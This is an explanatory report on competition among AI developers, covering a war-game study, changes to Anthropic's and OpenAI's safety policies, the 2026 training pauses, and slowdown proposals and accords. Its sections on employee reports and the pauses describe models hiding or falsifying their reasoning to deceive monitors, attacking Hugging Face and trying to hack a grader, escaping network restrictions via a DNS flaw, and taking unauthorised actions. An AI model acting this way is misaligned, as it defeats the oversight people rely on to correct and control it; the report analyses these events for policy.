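Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, includes negotiation, treaties and secret moves, which the laboratory race left out. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

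A typical game has eight to twelve players in four teams: the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, a team takes up to two political actions that it invents and divides its research effort among AI technologies. All teams commit to their moves at the same time and may keep some of them secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. Teams try either to build an AI system powerful enough to transform society or to gain a decisive advantage in military, cyber or diplomatic power. If a team deploys the transformative system, a dice roll usually decides whether it is safe.

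When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. Those that pursued the most powerful AI tended to neglect safety until the end or to press governments to pay for it. In most games, some teams secretly broke their public promises, for example by signing a treaty against dangerous research and then continuing it. The players rarely prioritized audits that might have caught this.

The last turns were often violent. In quite a few games, the side behind attacked the leader to stop it finishing, which is close to the war Rendall and colleagues fear. The governments often tried to negotiate at this point but usually ran out of time, and some hurried agreements collapsed within minutes. Games went best when the teams recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict ways to verify compliance.

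These games also suggest that the effect of openness depends on what is open. Public research encouraged companies to race, but secret preparations for cyberattacks seemed more destabilising than a visible military build-up. Emery-Xu and colleagues drew a similar lesson about secrecy from the missile race of the 1950s.

The game provides weaker evidence than the experiment, though it looks more like the real world. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed it so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so a race in the game partly reflects its rules. The three facilitators helped create the game, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and otherwise relied on client reports and memory. They also compared notes between games, so their impressions are not independent. No group played under different rules for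 comparison.

The choice of players may also have affected the results. In at least 25 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and many came from circles already worried about AI risk. Their knowledge made the moves more realistic, but they may have arrived expecting a dangerous race.

Role-play is more useful for finding possibilities than for estimating how likely they are. A planner could learn from a single game that the runner-up might attack, or that a company might sign a treaty and secretly break it. An experiment could then test whether inspections prevent such cheating. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring, commitments and coordinated slowdowns to later versions of their race.

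## What companies have done to their safety practice

In the laboratory experiment, players were more likely to take a risk when their rival had just taken one. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to write similar responses into their safety rules. Both promise safeguards against catastrophes, but both now let a competitor's conduct change how strict their own requirements are.

Besides company rules, the evidence includes events in 2026, when companies paused training, held models back and lost staff. Each of these events could have causes other than competition. Every frontier developer has rivals, so there is no comparison group without them. Competition is the most convincing explanation when a company cites it, or when a change would make little sense for a company without rivals.

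### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the central promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model crossed a threshold, such as giving serious help with a biological weapon, the company had to introduce stricter protections or stop. But from October 2024, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent ones.

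On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew this promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies do not. It still promises to delay its models in some situations, but these now depend on its competitors.

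| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

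A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress.

The table leaves out the most dangerous situation in a race, in which a careless competitor is close behind or already ahead. In that situation, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Even the first promise may rarely apply, because companies keep their best models private, which would make it hard to get clear evidence that nobody else is close.

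Anthropic calls its reason a collective action problem. If one developer pauses and others don't, it argues, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. It added that this had not happened yet. The company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

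Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons for the change other than competition. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade governments and other companies to act. Some of the strictest safeguards also seemed impossible for one company to implement alone. For example, the research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

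Competition still explains most of the change. A company without rivals could wait for a better test when the existing one was unclear, or for someone to work out how to meet a security standard that was currently impossible. Its investors might object to the lost revenue, but it would have no reason to fear that a less careful company would take its place.

The effect on safety is less clear, because Anthropic kept its existing protections and added new duties. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model largely because competitors' models are dangerous anyway, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. Outside review is required only in limited cases, mainly when the company has a highly capable model and removes important information from the public report.

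Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary, call version 3.0 the most significant update to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy so far. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks it more honest to break a commitment openly than to do so silently just before a release, but objects that Anthropic now relies on arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic. The objection is serious because, by the company's own account, its earlier promise had been manageable to keep, and it gave the promise up before reaching the levels where keeping it would have been much harder. Competitors therefore have little reason to rely on Anthropic's next promise.

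Companies have loosened their safety practices for different reasons. In May 2025, when Anthropic first activated its stricter protections, it decided that they need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the main danger came from many users getting round the filters, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. This argument would apply equally to a company without rivals. The timing is awkward, though, because Anthropic narrowed the standard just as it had to start meeting it.

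### Competitors in OpenAI's and Google's rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains an exception much like the one in Anthropic's old footnote. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical capability if it could create entirely new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical model.

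Since April 2025 the framework has let OpenAI lower these requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Four conditions apply:

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened.
- It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must acknowledge the change publicly.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support this claim.

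If a competitor published an unfiltered model that could help people make biological weapons, blocking ChatGPT from answering questions about them would prevent less harm, because a determined user could use the competitor's model instead. OpenAI could then weaken its own filter a great deal and still be more protective than the competitor.

The last condition prevents one kind of race to the bottom. If two companies both followed the clause, the less careful one could never use it, so they could not keep undercutting each other. But the least careful developer in the world could still set the minimum standard for everyone else. Open-weight models matter especially here because their developers can't take them back.

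OpenAI is not known to have announced any use of the clause. Competitors can also affect its ordinary decisions. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's safety leaders that recommends whether to release a model, considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI doesn't have to announce when this affects a recommendation, so outsiders might never learn that a careless rival had made the committee more lenient.

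In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it could now improve its models more often and therefore needed automated tests that could keep up, alongside slower expert studies. The same update removed political persuasion from the framework because it didn't meet new criteria for severe harm. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through other rules, and there is no sign that a competitor prompted the removal.

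In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were reaching or crossing the thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Two weeks after announcing the rewrite, it rated its model Astra Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

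Google DeepMind also warned in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

Laws in California and the European Union have begun to require leading developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and OpenAI (2026) issued a separate document in May to show how it complies. A company can still weaken its framework, but these laws make that harder to do quietly because critics can compare the published versions.

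### What employees and critics report

Employees can see whether a company follows its rules, though few of them speak under their own names. On 24 November 2026, Axios published the broadest account so far, based on at least 24 people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the summary in *오픈AI·앤트로픽, 인간 통제 벗어난 초강력 AI 미공개 의혹* (박, 2026), many employees think their company's strongest unreleased models would be hard to release safely. Some want to keep the most advanced models private or stop training new ones.

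The technical claims are more useful than the opinions, because the companies could confirm or refute them. Several sources said that the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning completely or written false reasoning to deceive the people monitoring them. Developers read a model's reasoning to notice when it plans to break a rule, so either behavior would weaken one of their main safeguards.

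OpenAI answered that it had introduced safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it was prepared to slow development or withhold a model even if this cost it money. In 박's account, neither company addressed the claim about false reasoning.

The Axios account is good evidence that many insiders are worried, but weaker evidence about the cause. Some employees fear that executives will put revenue before safety, while others think executives don't understand how serious the danger is. Competition could explain the first problem but not the second, and revenue would also tempt a company without rivals. The account also shows that both companies had so far kept these models from the public.

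Two employees criticized their companies openly. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September over safety concerns. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). The resignations are good evidence that both men were sincere, but they can't show what either company would have done without competitors.

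On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company.

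At the end of the month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top" by showing that responsible practices are possible and pressing others to adopt them. He accepts that this works best if Anthropic leads, and that leading also accelerates the whole field. He and his critics agree that Anthropic speeds up AI progress but disagree about whether its example makes other companies careful enough to compensate.

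The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists. Companies often reorganise without reducing the work, so the number of people assessing these risks before and after July would be better evidence than the name of their team.

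### The pauses of 2026

Each of the two leading companies voluntarily stopped training at least twice in 2026, so competition did not make it impossible to slow down.

| When | Company | What it delayed | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July |
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of training for deployment, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | A break-in by one of its models and the first assessment of Astra |
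| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | A model that got round its network restrictions |
| November | Anthropic | Its next model, for at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

The August pause came after an unreleased OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presents the break-in and the evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. The company kept many projects on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic said that its models had also broken into real systems during evaluations. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in one of the incidents behind Anthropic's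 summer pause.

On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training exploited a mistake in the system that translates internet names into addresses and gained limited access to the internet, which its developers had blocked. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has since built a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company also requires stronger evidence during training that a model will behave as intended. OpenAI published these details itself in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which suggests that competition has not stopped it from disclosing embarrassing failures.

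Some of the new precautions take a lot of computing power. OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If that applied to all its research, the same chips would do about a sixth less work. OpenAI adopted the monitoring even though a competitor that skipped it could use that computing power for other work.

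The two companies may have paused at around the same time because they had similar accidents. Each may also have found it easier to pause when its main rival was pausing. Either or both explanations could be true, and the dates alone aren't enough to tell which.

Competition probably affected how long the pauses lasted. Amodei thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, adds that Amodei does not intend to hold back alone while competitors overtake Anthropic, and that he hopes its delay will encourage other companies to call for a larger halt.

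Anthropic's latest promise suggests roughly how much competition affects the delays it will accept. Amodei wants lawmakers to make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The difference may be partly because this is a trial, but it is consistent with a company that would accept a longer delay if its competitors had to wait too.

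Accounts of the November decision differ on what was delayed. Nolan describes a delay in training the next model, whereas Johnson describes a delay in its public release and limits on employees' use of it. A delay in training slows the growth of capability, but a company that delays only the release can keep using the stronger model in its own research. Such hidden capability makes it harder for competitors to trust a slowdown. Amodei also describes earlier releases that Anthropic postponed because its filters against misuse weren't good enough.

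Anthropic gave up sales in April when it limited its Mythos model to selected partners, which suggests that companies don't rush every product to market. The limit protected the public from misuse but didn't necessarily slow Anthropic's own research. Government pressure can explain some later restrictions, since concern about Mythos led the White House to adopt what ChinaTalk describes as involuntary licensing in practice.

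Companies could achieve more by pausing together than by pausing alone, but competition law may discourage this. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that American authorities might treat some forms of cooperation as an illegal restriction of output. A company may therefore refuse a joint pause because it fears a lawsuit more than it fears its competitors.

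### When caution pays

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the November announcement. A fall would have been less surprising, because in Gan's model of the race a six-week delay reduces a lab's expected payoff by roughly 4%. Investors may have thought that a serious accident would cost more than a delay, or that the next model must be very powerful if it needs so much preparation. One morning's trading is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right, but it does show that a company can slow down without frightening shareholders.

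Researchers may reward caution more reliably than investors do. Amodei says many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. His evidence is anecdotal and he has a strong incentive to believe this, but the mechanism is plausible because a few skilled researchers can matter a great deal to a developer.

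Anthropic's influence on other companies is better documented. Within months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. Other companies have since introduced filters like Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. But Anthropic's example can also weaken safety practice. Now that it has dropped its promise to pause, a competitor that wants to do the same can cite that decision.

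Some work on catastrophic risks may also appeal to customers. Banks, like safety researchers, fear agents that break out of their restrictions. But Trout points out that a disaster caused by one AI company would damage the reputation of them all, much as the accident at Three Mile Island hurt the whole nuclear industry. Each company would bear only part of that loss, so each has too little reason to prevent such a disaster.

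Reliable figures on what customers will pay for safety are hard to find. A useful test would be whether businesses chose a model with much stronger safeguards over another of similar ability and price.

### Biological weapons

Filters that block help with biological weapons are harder to design than most because medicine uses the same knowledge. A model that can explain why a virus won't grow in a laboratory dish could help someone make a vaccine or a weapon.

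Anthropic distinguishes two levels of danger. At the lower level, a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. At the higher level, a well-funded team could use the model to develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists in the world who know how. Such a weapon might do as much damage as COVID-19, or more.

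For models at the lower level, Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to check questions and answers and block dangerous content. Trusted users can get exemptions, which might allow a vaccine laboratory to keep working. The company also pays outsiders to look for ways around the filters. For models at the higher level, it promises protections at least as strong, applied to more kinds of use. For the whole industry, it recommends tougher safeguards that even well-funded attackers could not reliably defeat, including safeguards against theft of the model.

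OpenAI tests whether its models can help with each stage of an attack, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and whether they can order materials over the internet. The company starts with automated tests. If the results are worrying or unclear, its Safety Advisory Group can ask for slower studies, including laboratory experiments.

Models now pass most of the quick tests. Anthropic says it can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but that the tests don't prove the risk is high either. A person who gets a good answer from a model still has to grow the organism, keep it alive and notice mistakes. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Developers have usually released stronger models by the time such a trial ends.

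*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is reassuring about beginners using those models, though a trial of this size could miss a moderate effect, and today's models are more than a year newer. The trial also did not test teams of trained scientists, whom Anthropic's higher level concerns.

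So far, biology offers little evidence that competition has weakened safeguards. Anthropic introduced its stricter protections without being sure that its models needed them. It also built an automated system to attack its own filters and compared the results with what outsiders found between April and September 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached its goal of matching or beating the outsiders almost three months early. However, Anthropic judged its own success, and its system may still have missed some weaknesses.

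Competition for scientists could push companies to relax their safety filters, because a biologist whose legitimate questions keep getting blocked may switch to another company's model. Exemptions for trusted users reduce this pressure, but they depend on the company checking applicants carefully. Outsiders can't easily tell how much legitimate research the filters block or how often a company relaxes them to keep a customer.

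### Chinese and Korean developers

Filters work less well for the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish. A company that runs its own model can check every question, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters. The developer can also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, though a skilled user can often undo this with more training.

At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency plans, and said that AI must always remain under human control. But ChinaTalk found no sign that the government was checking new models that summer for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity or biology. Government reviews have concentrated on political content. Developers talk regularly with regulators in private, though, so officials could have raised concerns that outsiders never heard about.

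Competition might explain why Chinese companies publish strong models so quickly, since a company that tested its models for as long as American developers often do would fall further behind. Other explanations are that their models were less capable and may have seemed less dangerous, that they publish weights to win users, and that no Chinese rule forced them to wait. Outsiders would need to know what tests the companies ran and whether any result ever delayed a release to separate these causes.

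Foreign testers have filled part of the gap with their cyberattack tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. These tests show what the models can do, not how carefully Moonshot and Zhipu prepared them. Independent ratings of safety practice are also limited because they depend heavily on what a company publishes, so a low score can reflect secrecy as well as neglect.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of advanced AI trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life. Even the largest Chinese models were well below that threshold in October, and the Korean contest models are smaller still, so these duties presumably don't yet apply to any of them, though the planned frontier model might be large enough.

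The Korean company Naver published an *AI Safety Framework* in 2024, before the judges removed Naver from the national contest. Neither of the contest's two main requirements concerns safety. A team that spent an extra month on safety tests would have less time to meet the rising performance target. The ministry could change this incentive by making safety results part of the score.

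## Proposals and agreements to slow or constrain the race

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that Anthropic and its competitors all slow down. He does not intend to hold his company back alone while others overtake it. The heads of three rival companies soon endorsed the essay. By the end of November, governments and companies had announced several agreements on the dangers of advanced AI, but none limits how fast anyone may develop it.

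### What Amodei would slow down

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Companies would still train new models, but they would spend more time making each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

Two developments changed Amodei's mind. AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models now help to build their successors. The second development was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could hijack computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

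Extra time helps only if researchers can use it. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time to prevent later dangers would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models can deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers can examine these failures directly. He believes another year or two of such work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

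His plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, nearly the same access as its employees. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments help where the law stands in the way.
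3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

In November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. Companies would have to assess an advanced model's risks before training it or using it internally, and the government could block a model it considered unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The outline also includes the wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build the next one.

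This wait would matter most if AI research became very fast. Suppose a model could build its successor in 30 days. A 90-day wait after each generation would cut the number a company could produce in a year from 12 to about three. If each generation took a year to build, the same wait would make the cycle only about a quarter longer. The effect would be smaller in both cases if people and older models continued the research during the wait, as they could.

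### How much time the American lead would buy

Amodei thinks democracies can slow down by no more than their lead. Qian quotes him reasoning that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will overtake them.

This limit makes his own goal of gaining an extra year or two hard to reach. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he says American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, and most tests of public models suggest three to eight months. Even if American companies used up the whole lead, they would gain a year at most.

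The rest would have to come from a larger lead or from China's cooperation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei supports tighter restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation. He is less hopeful about cooperation, and calls a global agreement on the pace of development "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. A slowdown could itself extend the lead, since Chinese companies that distil American models would have weaker ones to learn from, but nobody knows how large this effect would be.

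Nobody in Washington could tell Qian how large a lead over China would be enough, but several people wanted a larger one before they would feel comfortable about pacing. One way to extend the lead is to use AI to speed up AI research, but that is what Amodei wants to limit. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that America is already far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. This is plausible for a delay of a few weeks or months, but it doesn't justify a delay of two years. A government that wanted to act on this argument would still have to specify how large a lead is enough.

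### Support and criticism

OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needs to pace frontier development and promised to give evaluators the same kind of access. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". However, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would be a much weaker measure than slowing training.

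More than 1,300 people signed an open letter supporting pacing. The letter shows that the concern extends beyond a few executives, but it does not commit any company to a date or a limit.

According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Other critics disagreed with Amodei for different reasons. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think pacing is too weak and have a bill that would permanently ban AI too powerful for people to control. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam thinks pacing gives too much power to regulators, whom nobody would supervise, and to large companies that can afford the lawyers to shape the rules.

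Dave Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the company winning the race should set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while it called for restraint. Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside some banks. In his newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

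Events since September support Karpf on this point. Evaluators have started work at Anthropic, but thezvi writes that the companies have not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator without legal powers can only ask for more access or leave. Amodei himself says nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, and his legislation would make the evaluators compulsory.

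### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

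Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the one-page text. It asks each company for four layers of controls and audits.

| Layer | What the company should do | What the company can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent unintended hacking | How much danger is too much |
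| Internal checks | Have a team test whether the controls work and make sure somebody fixes any faults | How quickly to fix them |
| Outside audit | Work with an independent auditor or evaluator | Which auditor to use and how it should test |
| Board oversight | Appoint an independent committee of directors to receive the reports | Whether to delay a model because of them |

The first layer covers training as well as release, which is valuable because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real systems during testing. The third layer could catch problems that a company's own staff miss or would rather ignore. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so one company could pass a much easier audit than another.

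Under the accord, the companies will also meet regularly to write safety standards and best practices. It says "it may make sense" to turn the four layers into law. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", isn't legally enforceable and contains no penalties, so a company that ignored it would risk only its reputation.

The accord also has no provisions on speed, which is why Gan expects it not to slow the race. A company could follow all four layers and still train a stronger model every month. Amodei says the accord encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators. That fairly describes the third layer, but a company could also satisfy its wording with an annual visit from an auditor, who would see far less than someone working on site.

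### The Paris Call and the United Nations

Ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limit on risk.

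OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the accord and the Paris Call. Google and Meta signed only the accord, and Microsoft signed only the Paris Call. Neither the United States nor China joined the Paris Call. The Paris Call's advantage over the accord is that several governments take part, so an alert could reach more than one country. Its wording on testing is weaker, because the accord calls for an outside audit of every signatory, while under the Paris Call somebody can decide that a test isn't appropriate.

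On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). All 193 UN member states had already met in Geneva in July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026).

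| | White House accord | Paris Call | UN appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is behind it | US president and six companies | Six countries and ten companies | The Secretary-General |
| Outside checks | An auditor for each company | Testing "where appropriate" | Independent oversight, still to be designed |
| Deadline | None | None | One year for a framework |
| Penalties | None | None | None so far |
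| Limit on speed | None | None | None so far |

Of the three, only Guterres' appeal aims at rules for every country, and it is the one that the United States, which has the strongest developers, supports least. At a summit in India in February, American officials promoted "the rejection of global governance", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Trump took the same position in China in November, opposing "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

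### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. At the White House in September, they set up a regular dialogue on the benefits and risks of advanced AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which mentions no limit on either country's models. Before that meeting, Trump had said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same.

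On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The talks could help prevent the kind of false alarm that started the missile race of the 1950s. If a Chinese AI agent accidentally attacked an American network, a quick message might also persuade Washington that nobody had ordered the attack.

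When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Bessent announced this on television, but VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. The two governments could therefore disagree about what they promised, for example whether a person must approve each attack or only the general plan.

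Chinese official statements support human control of AI but don't offer to slow its development. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Xi said in Washington that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The state news agency Xinhua reported similar remarks by Xi in Shenzhen, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The AI Plus plan requires every ministry to spread AI as quickly as possible.

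China's state press also distrusts the American idea of pacing. Alberto quotes the Global Times calling Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development" and keep an American monopoly. The accusation has some basis, because Amodei openly wants to combine talks with export controls that keep China behind. Those controls could give China a reason to negotiate, but it is unlikely to accept permanent second place in return for safety. An agreement would therefore probably have to say when the controls would loosen.

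### South Korea's position

The South Korean government doesn't seem to have published a reply to Amodei's plan. Its AI Basic Act doesn't limit how fast developers may improve their models, and its frontier programme is an attempt to catch up.

South Korea might still gain from a slowdown by the leaders. Its performance target is tied to the best models, so the target would rise more slowly if American companies paused. A rule that applied to every frontier model would be less attractive, because it could stop the Korean project just as it came close to the leaders. Korean negotiators would therefore have good reason to ask whether a limit depended on a model's capability or on who had built it.

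### What inspectors could check

A company or country that slows down needs to know that its rivals have slowed down too. Before one of the summits, Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan of CNAS, a Washington think tank, made this point in the title of their commentary, *U.S.-China AI Agreements Need Verification, Not Trust*.

Chips are the easiest thing to check, because they are physical objects and few companies make the best ones. Inspectors could compare sales records with the machines in a data centre and work out how much training was possible. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips and each performs 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second. Together they perform 10¹⁹ a second, so they need 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in both South Korea's law and China's draft export rules. If an agreement prohibited larger training runs, inspectors would know that this site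 could not exceed the limit in a month.

Electricity use provides a second check. If each chip and its cooling used two kilowatts, the site would draw 20 megawatts at full load. If the meter showed 20 megawatts every day, the operator could not credibly claim that the machines had been idle all summer. But the meter can't show whether the chips were training one large model, running hundreds of small experiments or answering customers' questions.

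Training records can fill some of this gap. They show when a run started, how many chips it used, what data went in and how the model scored during training. A company could delete or falsify them, so inspectors would compare them with its metered electricity use. If the records accounted for only 60% of the electricity, the company would have to explain the rest. Embedded evaluators could also talk to engineers and check whether a new model was helping with research during a compulsory wait.

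Several things would remain hidden even from good inspectors:

- They can't count chips in a data centre they don't know about, and a Chinese company may rent chips in a third country.
- They can't measure progress from compute alone. A better training method might produce the same model with half the calculations, and distillation can save even more.
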